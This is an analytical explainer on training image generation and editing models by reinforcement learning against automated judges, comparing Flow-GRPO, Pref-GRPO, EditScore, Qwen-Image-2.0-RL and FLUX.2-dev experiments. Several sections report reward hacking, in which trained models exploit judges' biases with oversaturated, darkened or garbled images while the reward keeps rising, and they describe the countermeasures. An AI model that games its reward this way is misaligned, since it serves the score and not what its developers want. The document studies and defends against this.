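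*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) tested edits that added weather such as rain or snow to photographs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter than the average of three judges with every company's images. It accepted 43.8% of images overall, about 20 points below that average. The gap was similar for the rain and snow edits made by Google's model, at 21 to 22 points. For the rain edits, Gemini accepted 65.0%, compared with an average of 86.7%. The paper suggests that this lower rate could be self-criticism, but Gemini seems to have treated Google's edits much like other companies' edits.

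Comparing judges with each other can't reveal a preference they all share, such as one for the polished look of commercial image models. Researchers would need people's ratings of the same images to detect it.

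## What happens when an image model is trained against a judge?

An image model trained against a judge gets better at whatever raises the judge's score. That usually includes some of what people want, but any mistake the judge makes consistently becomes another way to earn reward.

### One training step with Flow-GRPO

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted GRPO to flow-matching models, the kind behind most current image generators. These models turn random noise into an image over a few dozen denoising steps. At each step, a network predicts the direction in which to change the image.

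Normally, the same starting noise leads to the same image. GRPO needs varied images to compare, and a probability for each denoising step so it can make good steps more likely. Flow-GRPO therefore adds fresh noise at every step and corrects the predicted direction so that the model still produces the same range of images.

Luo and colleagues used this method to train the editing model OmniGen2 with EditScore as the judge. One training step went as follows:

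1. OmniGen2 made 12 edits for each of 24 inputs, or 288 in total.
2. EditScore scored every finished edit. This took 576 queries, presumably one per edit for semantic consistency and one for perceptual quality. They ran in about 18 seconds on eight H100 GPUs, roughly a fifth of the time for the whole step.
3. Within each group of 12, the program turned the rewards into advantages, using A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
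4. The program updated OmniGen2 so that the denoising steps behind edits with positive advantages became more likely and those behind edits with negative advantages became less likely.

For the update, let ρ be the probability of a denoising step under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that made the edit. Training makes

average of min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

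as large as possible, where "clip" keeps ρ within ε of 1. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an edit has an advantage of 1.41. Raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 increases the first term from 1.41 to about 1.70, but raising it further adds nothing, so one batch has little incentive to change the model drastically. The KL term discourages drift from the original model over the whole of training.

The judge scores only the finished image, and *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the advantage is the same at every denoising step. If an edit has a good layout but smeared textures, a low score discourages the early steps that set the layout as much as the later steps that smeared the textures.

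Generating images during training takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues cut the denoising steps for these images from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Cutting steps may work less well for image editing. In Luo's experiments, using 12 steps instead of 20 lowered the trained model's benchmark score from 7.21 to 6.98 out of 10.

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same loop of sampling, scoring, normalizing and updating as a generic recipe. The recipe works with any reward, so the result depends heavily on the judge.

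### The illusory advantage

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences, as in the second of these two groups of four images.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 5, 8 | 5.0 | 2.12 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 8.0, 8.1, 8.1, 8.2 | 8.1 | 0.07 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |

Training changes the model equally strongly in response to both groups, although the judge gave the images in the second group nearly equal scores. An error of 0.1 in one score is about 1.4 standard deviations in the second group but only 0.05 in the first, so the same error has about 30 times as much effect in the second.

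Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. They found that judges such as HPSv2 and UnifiedReward often give nearly identical scores to images made for the same prompt. HPSv2's scores for such images varied less than UnifiedReward's, and training against HPSv2 led to reward hacking sooner. That fits their explanation, but the two judges also differ in many other ways.

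Amplified noise probably isn't enough to cause hacking. Random errors push the image model in different directions from one group to the next, so they should mostly cancel out and slow training, whereas a consistent bias pushes it the same way every time. If a judge gives darker images a tiny bonus, the bonus hardly affects the advantages in a group with large differences in quality, but it can determine them when the images are nearly equal in quality.

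### Win rates instead of scores

In Pref-GRPO, the judge compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is its win rate. An image that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 5/7 ≈ 0.71. GRPO then turns the win rates into advantages as usual.

Wang and colleagues argue that this works because win rates spread out between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is larger. But GRPO divides by that standard deviation too. If comparisons rank the images above in the same order as the scores, and a tie counts as half a win, both groups get win rates of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The advantages are then ±1.41 again. Win rates alone therefore don't stop training from acting on trivial differences.

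Win rates limit how far one image can stand out. If one of eight images has an extreme score and the other seven have equal scores, its advantage is √7 ≈ 2.65. With win rates, the top image in a consistent ranking of eight gets only about 1.53, however large its lead. An image that exploits a flaw in the judge therefore gets a smaller advantage.

The group trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with several rewards, generating eight images per prompt. Pref-GRPO used UnifiedReward-Think as its judge. The table shows scores out of 100 on UniGenBench and GenEval, two benchmarks of prompt following.

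| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.8 | 64.9 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rate calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 |

On UniGenBench, a model trained with Pref-GRPO scored 5.8 points higher than one trained on UnifiedReward's scores, with gains of more than 12 points on text in images and on logical reasoning. Converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates added only 0.7 points. The other 5.1 came with a switch to a different judge, which compares images directly and reasons before it answers. On these benchmarks, the better judge mattered much more than the form of the reward.

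The sample images are stronger evidence for training on win rates. Training directly on UnifiedReward's scores made the images unnaturally dark, and training on win rates calculated from the same scores greatly reduced this darkening.

Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the judge's verdicts at random, which lowered the UniGenBench score only from 69.5 to 67.9. The method is evidently robust to random mistakes. The test doesn't show what happens when the mistakes all favour the same kind of image.

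Comparing images takes longer than scoring them, but the difference is smaller than the number of calls suggests because a server can handle many calls at once. Switching from scoring to comparing increased the judge's part of each training step from 3 to 7 seconds with eight images per group, and from 5 to 22 seconds with 16.

### Visible signs of reward hacking

The signs of reward hacking depend on the judge. With HPSv2 as the reward, FLUX.1-dev's images became heavily oversaturated and their quality collapsed around step 160, while the reward kept rising. UnifiedReward caused a slower drift towards darker images. Using the sum of the HPSv2 and CLIP scores as the reward reduced the artifacts but didn't remove them.

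Rewards that measure one thing precisely can also damage other aspects of the images. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with three rewards, each with and without the KL penalty. The first used GenEval's object detector, the second compared the letters in the image with the requested text, and the third was PickScore. The last column shows DeQA, an automatic measure of technical image quality, on other prompts.

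| Reward | KL penalty | Result on the rewarded task | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | GenEval 63%, text 59%, PickScore 21.7 | 4.07 |
| GenEval | No | 95% | 2.77 |
| GenEval | Yes | 95% | 4.01 |
| Correct text | No | 93% | 3.66 |
| Correct text | Yes | 92% | 4.06 |
| PickScore | No | 23.4 | 4.16 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.3 | 4.22 |

Without the penalty, the model reached 95% on GenEval, but its images became much worse. With the penalty, it did equally well on GenEval and its images kept nearly all their quality, although training took longer. For some prompts, the model still produced images that exploited the reward.

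Training against PickScore caused a different problem, which DeQA doesn't measure. Without the penalty, the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave almost the same picture. A judge that scores images one at a time can't detect this, because each image may be good on its own.

The damage may not show up in other automatic judges' scores either. The FLUX.1-dev model trained on HPSv2 followed prompts less well than the original, yet it scored higher on PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, none of which had supplied its reward. These three were trained on similar kinds of preference, so they probably reward some of the same qualities as HPSv2. A developer who uses a second judge to check for hacking should choose one that tests something different, and should also look at the images.

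### EditScore's study on OmniGen2

Luo and colleagues kept the editing model and training method fixed and changed only the judge. The table shows each judge's accuracy on the EditScore benchmark and the GEdit-Bench scores (out of 10) of the model trained against it.

| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Semantic consistency | Perceptual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 6.72 | 7.20 | 6.28 |
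| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.2% | 6.87 | 6.86 | 6.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1% | 6.89 | 7.21 | 6.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.5% | 7.24 | 7.41 | 6.73 |
| EditScore-7B, average of four runs | 72.7% | 7.20 | 7.46 | 6.68 |
| EditScore from Qwen3-VL-8B, average of four runs | – | 7.27 | 7.77 | 6.89 |

The weakest judge made the model slightly worse overall, because it improved semantic consistency a little but lowered picture quality by more. The 72B version helped a little, although its training was reportedly unstable. EditScore-7B, a tenth of its size, produced nearly three times the improvement and practically matched GPT-4.1.

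A GPT model scores GEdit-Bench, so the comparison favours judges that score edits the way GPT models do. These include GPT-4.1 itself and EditScore, which was trained on GPT-4.1's labels.

One check used EmuEdit, a benchmark that measures image and text similarity instead of using a GPT model. Training with EditScore raised the two measures of similarity to the source image from 0.876 to 0.900 and from 0.822 to 0.870, both higher than after training with GPT-4.1. But an unedited image would get perfect scores on both. The measure of whether the edit matches the requested result barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.310. The EmuEdit results therefore show that the trained model preserves more of the source image, but give little evidence that it follows instructions better.

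On another benchmark, ImgEdit-Bench, training against EditScore-7B raised the image model's score from 3.40 to 3.63. With the 72B Qwen judge, the model reached 3.60, so the clear difference between the two judges on GEdit-Bench almost disappears on ImgEdit-Bench.

Luo and colleagues also used EditScore to train a different editor, FLUX.1 Kontext Dev. Its GEdit-Bench score rose from 6.15 to 6.87, so the benefit isn't specific to OmniGen2. A newer training algorithm, TempFlow-GRPO, raised OmniGen2's score to 7.21, which is 0.53 higher than with Flow-GRPO. That gain is twice the difference between using EditScore and using the 72B Qwen model as the judge, so results depend on the training algorithm as well as the judge.

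Finally, resampling the test edits 10,000 times gave EditScore a lead of 0.28 over the 72B judge, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.45. The interval accounts for the choice of test edits, but not for variation between training runs. None of these checks included human ratings of the trained model's edits.

### Does a wider spread of scores help?

GPT-5 labelled more accurately than GPT-4.1, but the EditScore judge trained on GPT-4.1's labels produced a slightly better editing model than the one trained on GPT-5's. This held whether GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 scored the results, so the difference is unlikely to be just an evaluator's bias toward the model derived from its own labels.

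Luo and colleagues attribute the result to the wider spread of the first judge's scores. If a judge gives every edit nearly the same score, the model can learn little from the scores. They conclude that the variance of a judge's scores can matter more than the judge's accuracy, and cite a similar finding by Razin and colleagues.

This explanation is incomplete for GRPO. Multiplying every score by 1.13, about the ratio of the two judges' standard deviations, also multiplies each group's standard deviation by 1.13 and leaves the advantages unchanged. A wider spread can help only if it comes with another change, such as fewer ties between whole-number scores or larger real differences between edits relative to the judge's random errors. The reported standard deviation measures neither, and it seems to cover all the scores together, while GRPO uses only the differences within a group.

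The result may also be due to chance, since the two editing models' scores differ by less than 0.1, while the interval for EditScore's lead over the 72B judge extended about 0.17 in each direction.

### Rewards in Qwen-Image-2.0-RL

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, describe reinforcement learning on a much stronger image model, with several judges at once. For text-to-image generation, separate rewards cover match with the prompt, aesthetics and portraits. For editing, there are two main rewards:

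- A vision-language model receives the source image, the instruction and the result. It splits the instruction into core and secondary requirements, checks both, and checks that the image is coherent.
- A separate face model measures whether the person still has the same identity. The group added it because a vision-language model could judge the overall structure but didn't reliably detect subtle changes to a face.

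The vision-language judges rate images from 1 to 5, and the reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If a judge gives a probability of 0.1 to a 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the reward is 4.2. Ties are much rarer than they would be with whole-number rewards. The program normalizes each reward within its group before adding the rewards together, so one with a larger range can't dominate the total.

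Xu and colleagues report that training on all 40 denoising steps led to reward hacking within a few iterations. They instead trained on only some of the steps, mainly the early, noisy ones that determine the layout. They also had the original model make several images for each prompt and dropped prompts whose highest and lowest rewards were close. This removes many of the groups that would produce an illusory advantage.

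Another problem involved classifier-free guidance, in which the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. When the group left guidance out of training, the rewards rose steadily, but the model gradually lost its ability to reproduce artistic styles and celebrities' likenesses. When they used it both to generate images and to update the model, the images collapsed. Using it only to generate the images avoided both problems.

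The group trained one model for generation and one for editing, then trained a single model to imitate both. In public arenas where people vote between anonymous images, its Elo rating rose from 1,115 to 1,193 for generation and from 1,256 to 1,349 for editing. These gains imply expected win rates of about 61% and 63% against its predecessor. The votes are better evidence than a score from another judge, but they reflect the whole pipeline, so they don't show how much any one reward contributed.

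### Absolute scores against pairs

Xu and colleagues also trained two aesthetic judges from the same vision-language model, one to predict people's scores from 1 to 5 and the other on pairs of images using the Bradley-Terry loss. They then used each judge as the reward. The judge trained on scores led to images with finer texture and fewer artifacts, so they used that method for all their vision-language judges. They suggest that a score indicates how good an image is, while a pair indicates only which image is better.

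The evidence is sample images for three prompts, with no count of how often people preferred either version. The labels differed in content as well as format. Annotators scored single images separately for quality and for fidelity, which covers correct structure and freedom from artifacts. For pairs, they gave one verdict using a fixed order of priorities, from match to the prompt down to aesthetic appeal. The first judge may have worked better because its labels were more detailed about defects.

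### Combining preferences with rubrics

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026) describes training FLUX.2-dev, a strong image model with 32 billion parameters, on preferences alone. The reward came from either PickScore or the researchers' own preference model, built from Arena votes. In both cases the reward kept rising, but the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. They also followed the prompt less and less.

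The recipe adds two scores meant to prevent this, one for requested content (faithfulness) and one for unwanted additions (constraints). Each comes from a checklist of questions written for the prompt, which Qwen3.6-27B answers during training. The constraints score applies only to prompts that a classifier labels "strict", such as one for a spaceship with no background, because someone who writes "cat in red moccasins" may welcome some scenery. Two of the developers labelled 400 prompts themselves, and their labels matched the classifier's 89.5% of the time.

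After this first stage, the developers examined 205 prompts on which the trained model had done badly. They found two recurring hacks: garbled text that nobody had requested, and photorealism in images that should have been drawings. They added a detector for each. To detect drift towards photorealism, the judge compares the image with one from the original model, with the pair presented in both orders.

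The detectors work as a veto. If an image contains garbled text, a preference reward of +1.2 becomes 0, while a reward of −0.5 stays at −0.5. An image with clean text gets no bonus, so the model can't raise its reward just by satisfying the detector.

The next table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained model's image to the original FLUX.2-dev's on 1,000 prompts. Most figures have a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

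| Rewards | With the Arena preference model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Constraints added for all prompts | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| Constraints added for strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Strict constraints, and detectors as extra rewards | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Strict constraints, and detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
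| Average of the models with and without the veto | 66.0% | 62.6% |

With a faithfulness reward but no preference reward, the model scored only 36.6%, so training needs both. In the ablation, the veto also worked much better than rewarding the model for passing the detectors, but it didn't improve on having no detectors. It helped only when the developers averaged the parameters of the two models, which had different weaknesses.

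The developers trained each version once and used these same prompts to choose the best of its five checkpoints, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. On 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2, the version using preference and faithfulness scored 55.6%, the version that added constraints for strict prompts scored 56.3%, and the averaged model scored 60.1%. The benefit of the constraints nearly disappears on this benchmark, possibly because its prompts are simpler.

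This recipe also avoids the illusory advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If the two groups of four images from the earlier example made up a batch, the standard deviation would be about 2.16. Advantages would then range from −1.39 to 1.39 in the group with large differences, but only from −0.05 to 0.05 in the group of nearly equal images. The developers didn't test this choice separately, so its contribution is unknown.

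On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote, FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202. Ideogram 4, a stronger model that the developers trained without the detectors, rose from 1,204 to 1,224. The preference model and the training prompts also came from Arena, so the gains may be smaller for users with different tastes or requests.

### Do comparisons or scores give better rewards?

Pref-GRPO favours comparisons and Qwen-Image-2.0-RL favours absolute scores, but the two experiments tested different things. Qwen-Image-2.0-RL changed the labels used to train the judge, and both of its judges then scored one image at a time. Pref-GRPO changed how the judge assessed images during reinforcement learning. A judge could learn from absolute scores and still provide a better reward by comparing images.

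The explanations conflict. Wang and colleagues treat the size of a small score difference as mostly noise, while Xu and colleagues consider it useful information. Both could be right about their own judges. UnifiedReward's scores were tightly bunched, so converting them to win rates discarded little of value. The Qwen judges were trained to use a five-point scale and gave fractional scores, and the prompt filter had already removed many groups with small differences, so the size of a score difference is more likely to be informative.

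The best evidence for having judges compare images rather than score them comes from the Swap-Pair experiments, in which training against the same judge produced a better image model when the judge compared images than when it scored them. That judge had no special training in scoring, so switching to comparisons might help less with a judge that was well trained to score.

The evidence against training judges on pairs is weaker. The Arena preference model was trained only on pairs and scores single images, and it contributed to a large improvement in human votes once checklists covered what it missed. EditReward and EditHF also predicted people's preferences more accurately when trained on pairs than when trained on scores, although predicting preferences accurately doesn't guarantee a good reward.

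To settle the matter, researchers would need to collect scores and pairwise choices for the same images, using the same criteria, and train one judge on the scores and another on the choices. They could then train four image models, using each judge once to score images and once to compare them, and have people vote on the models' images.
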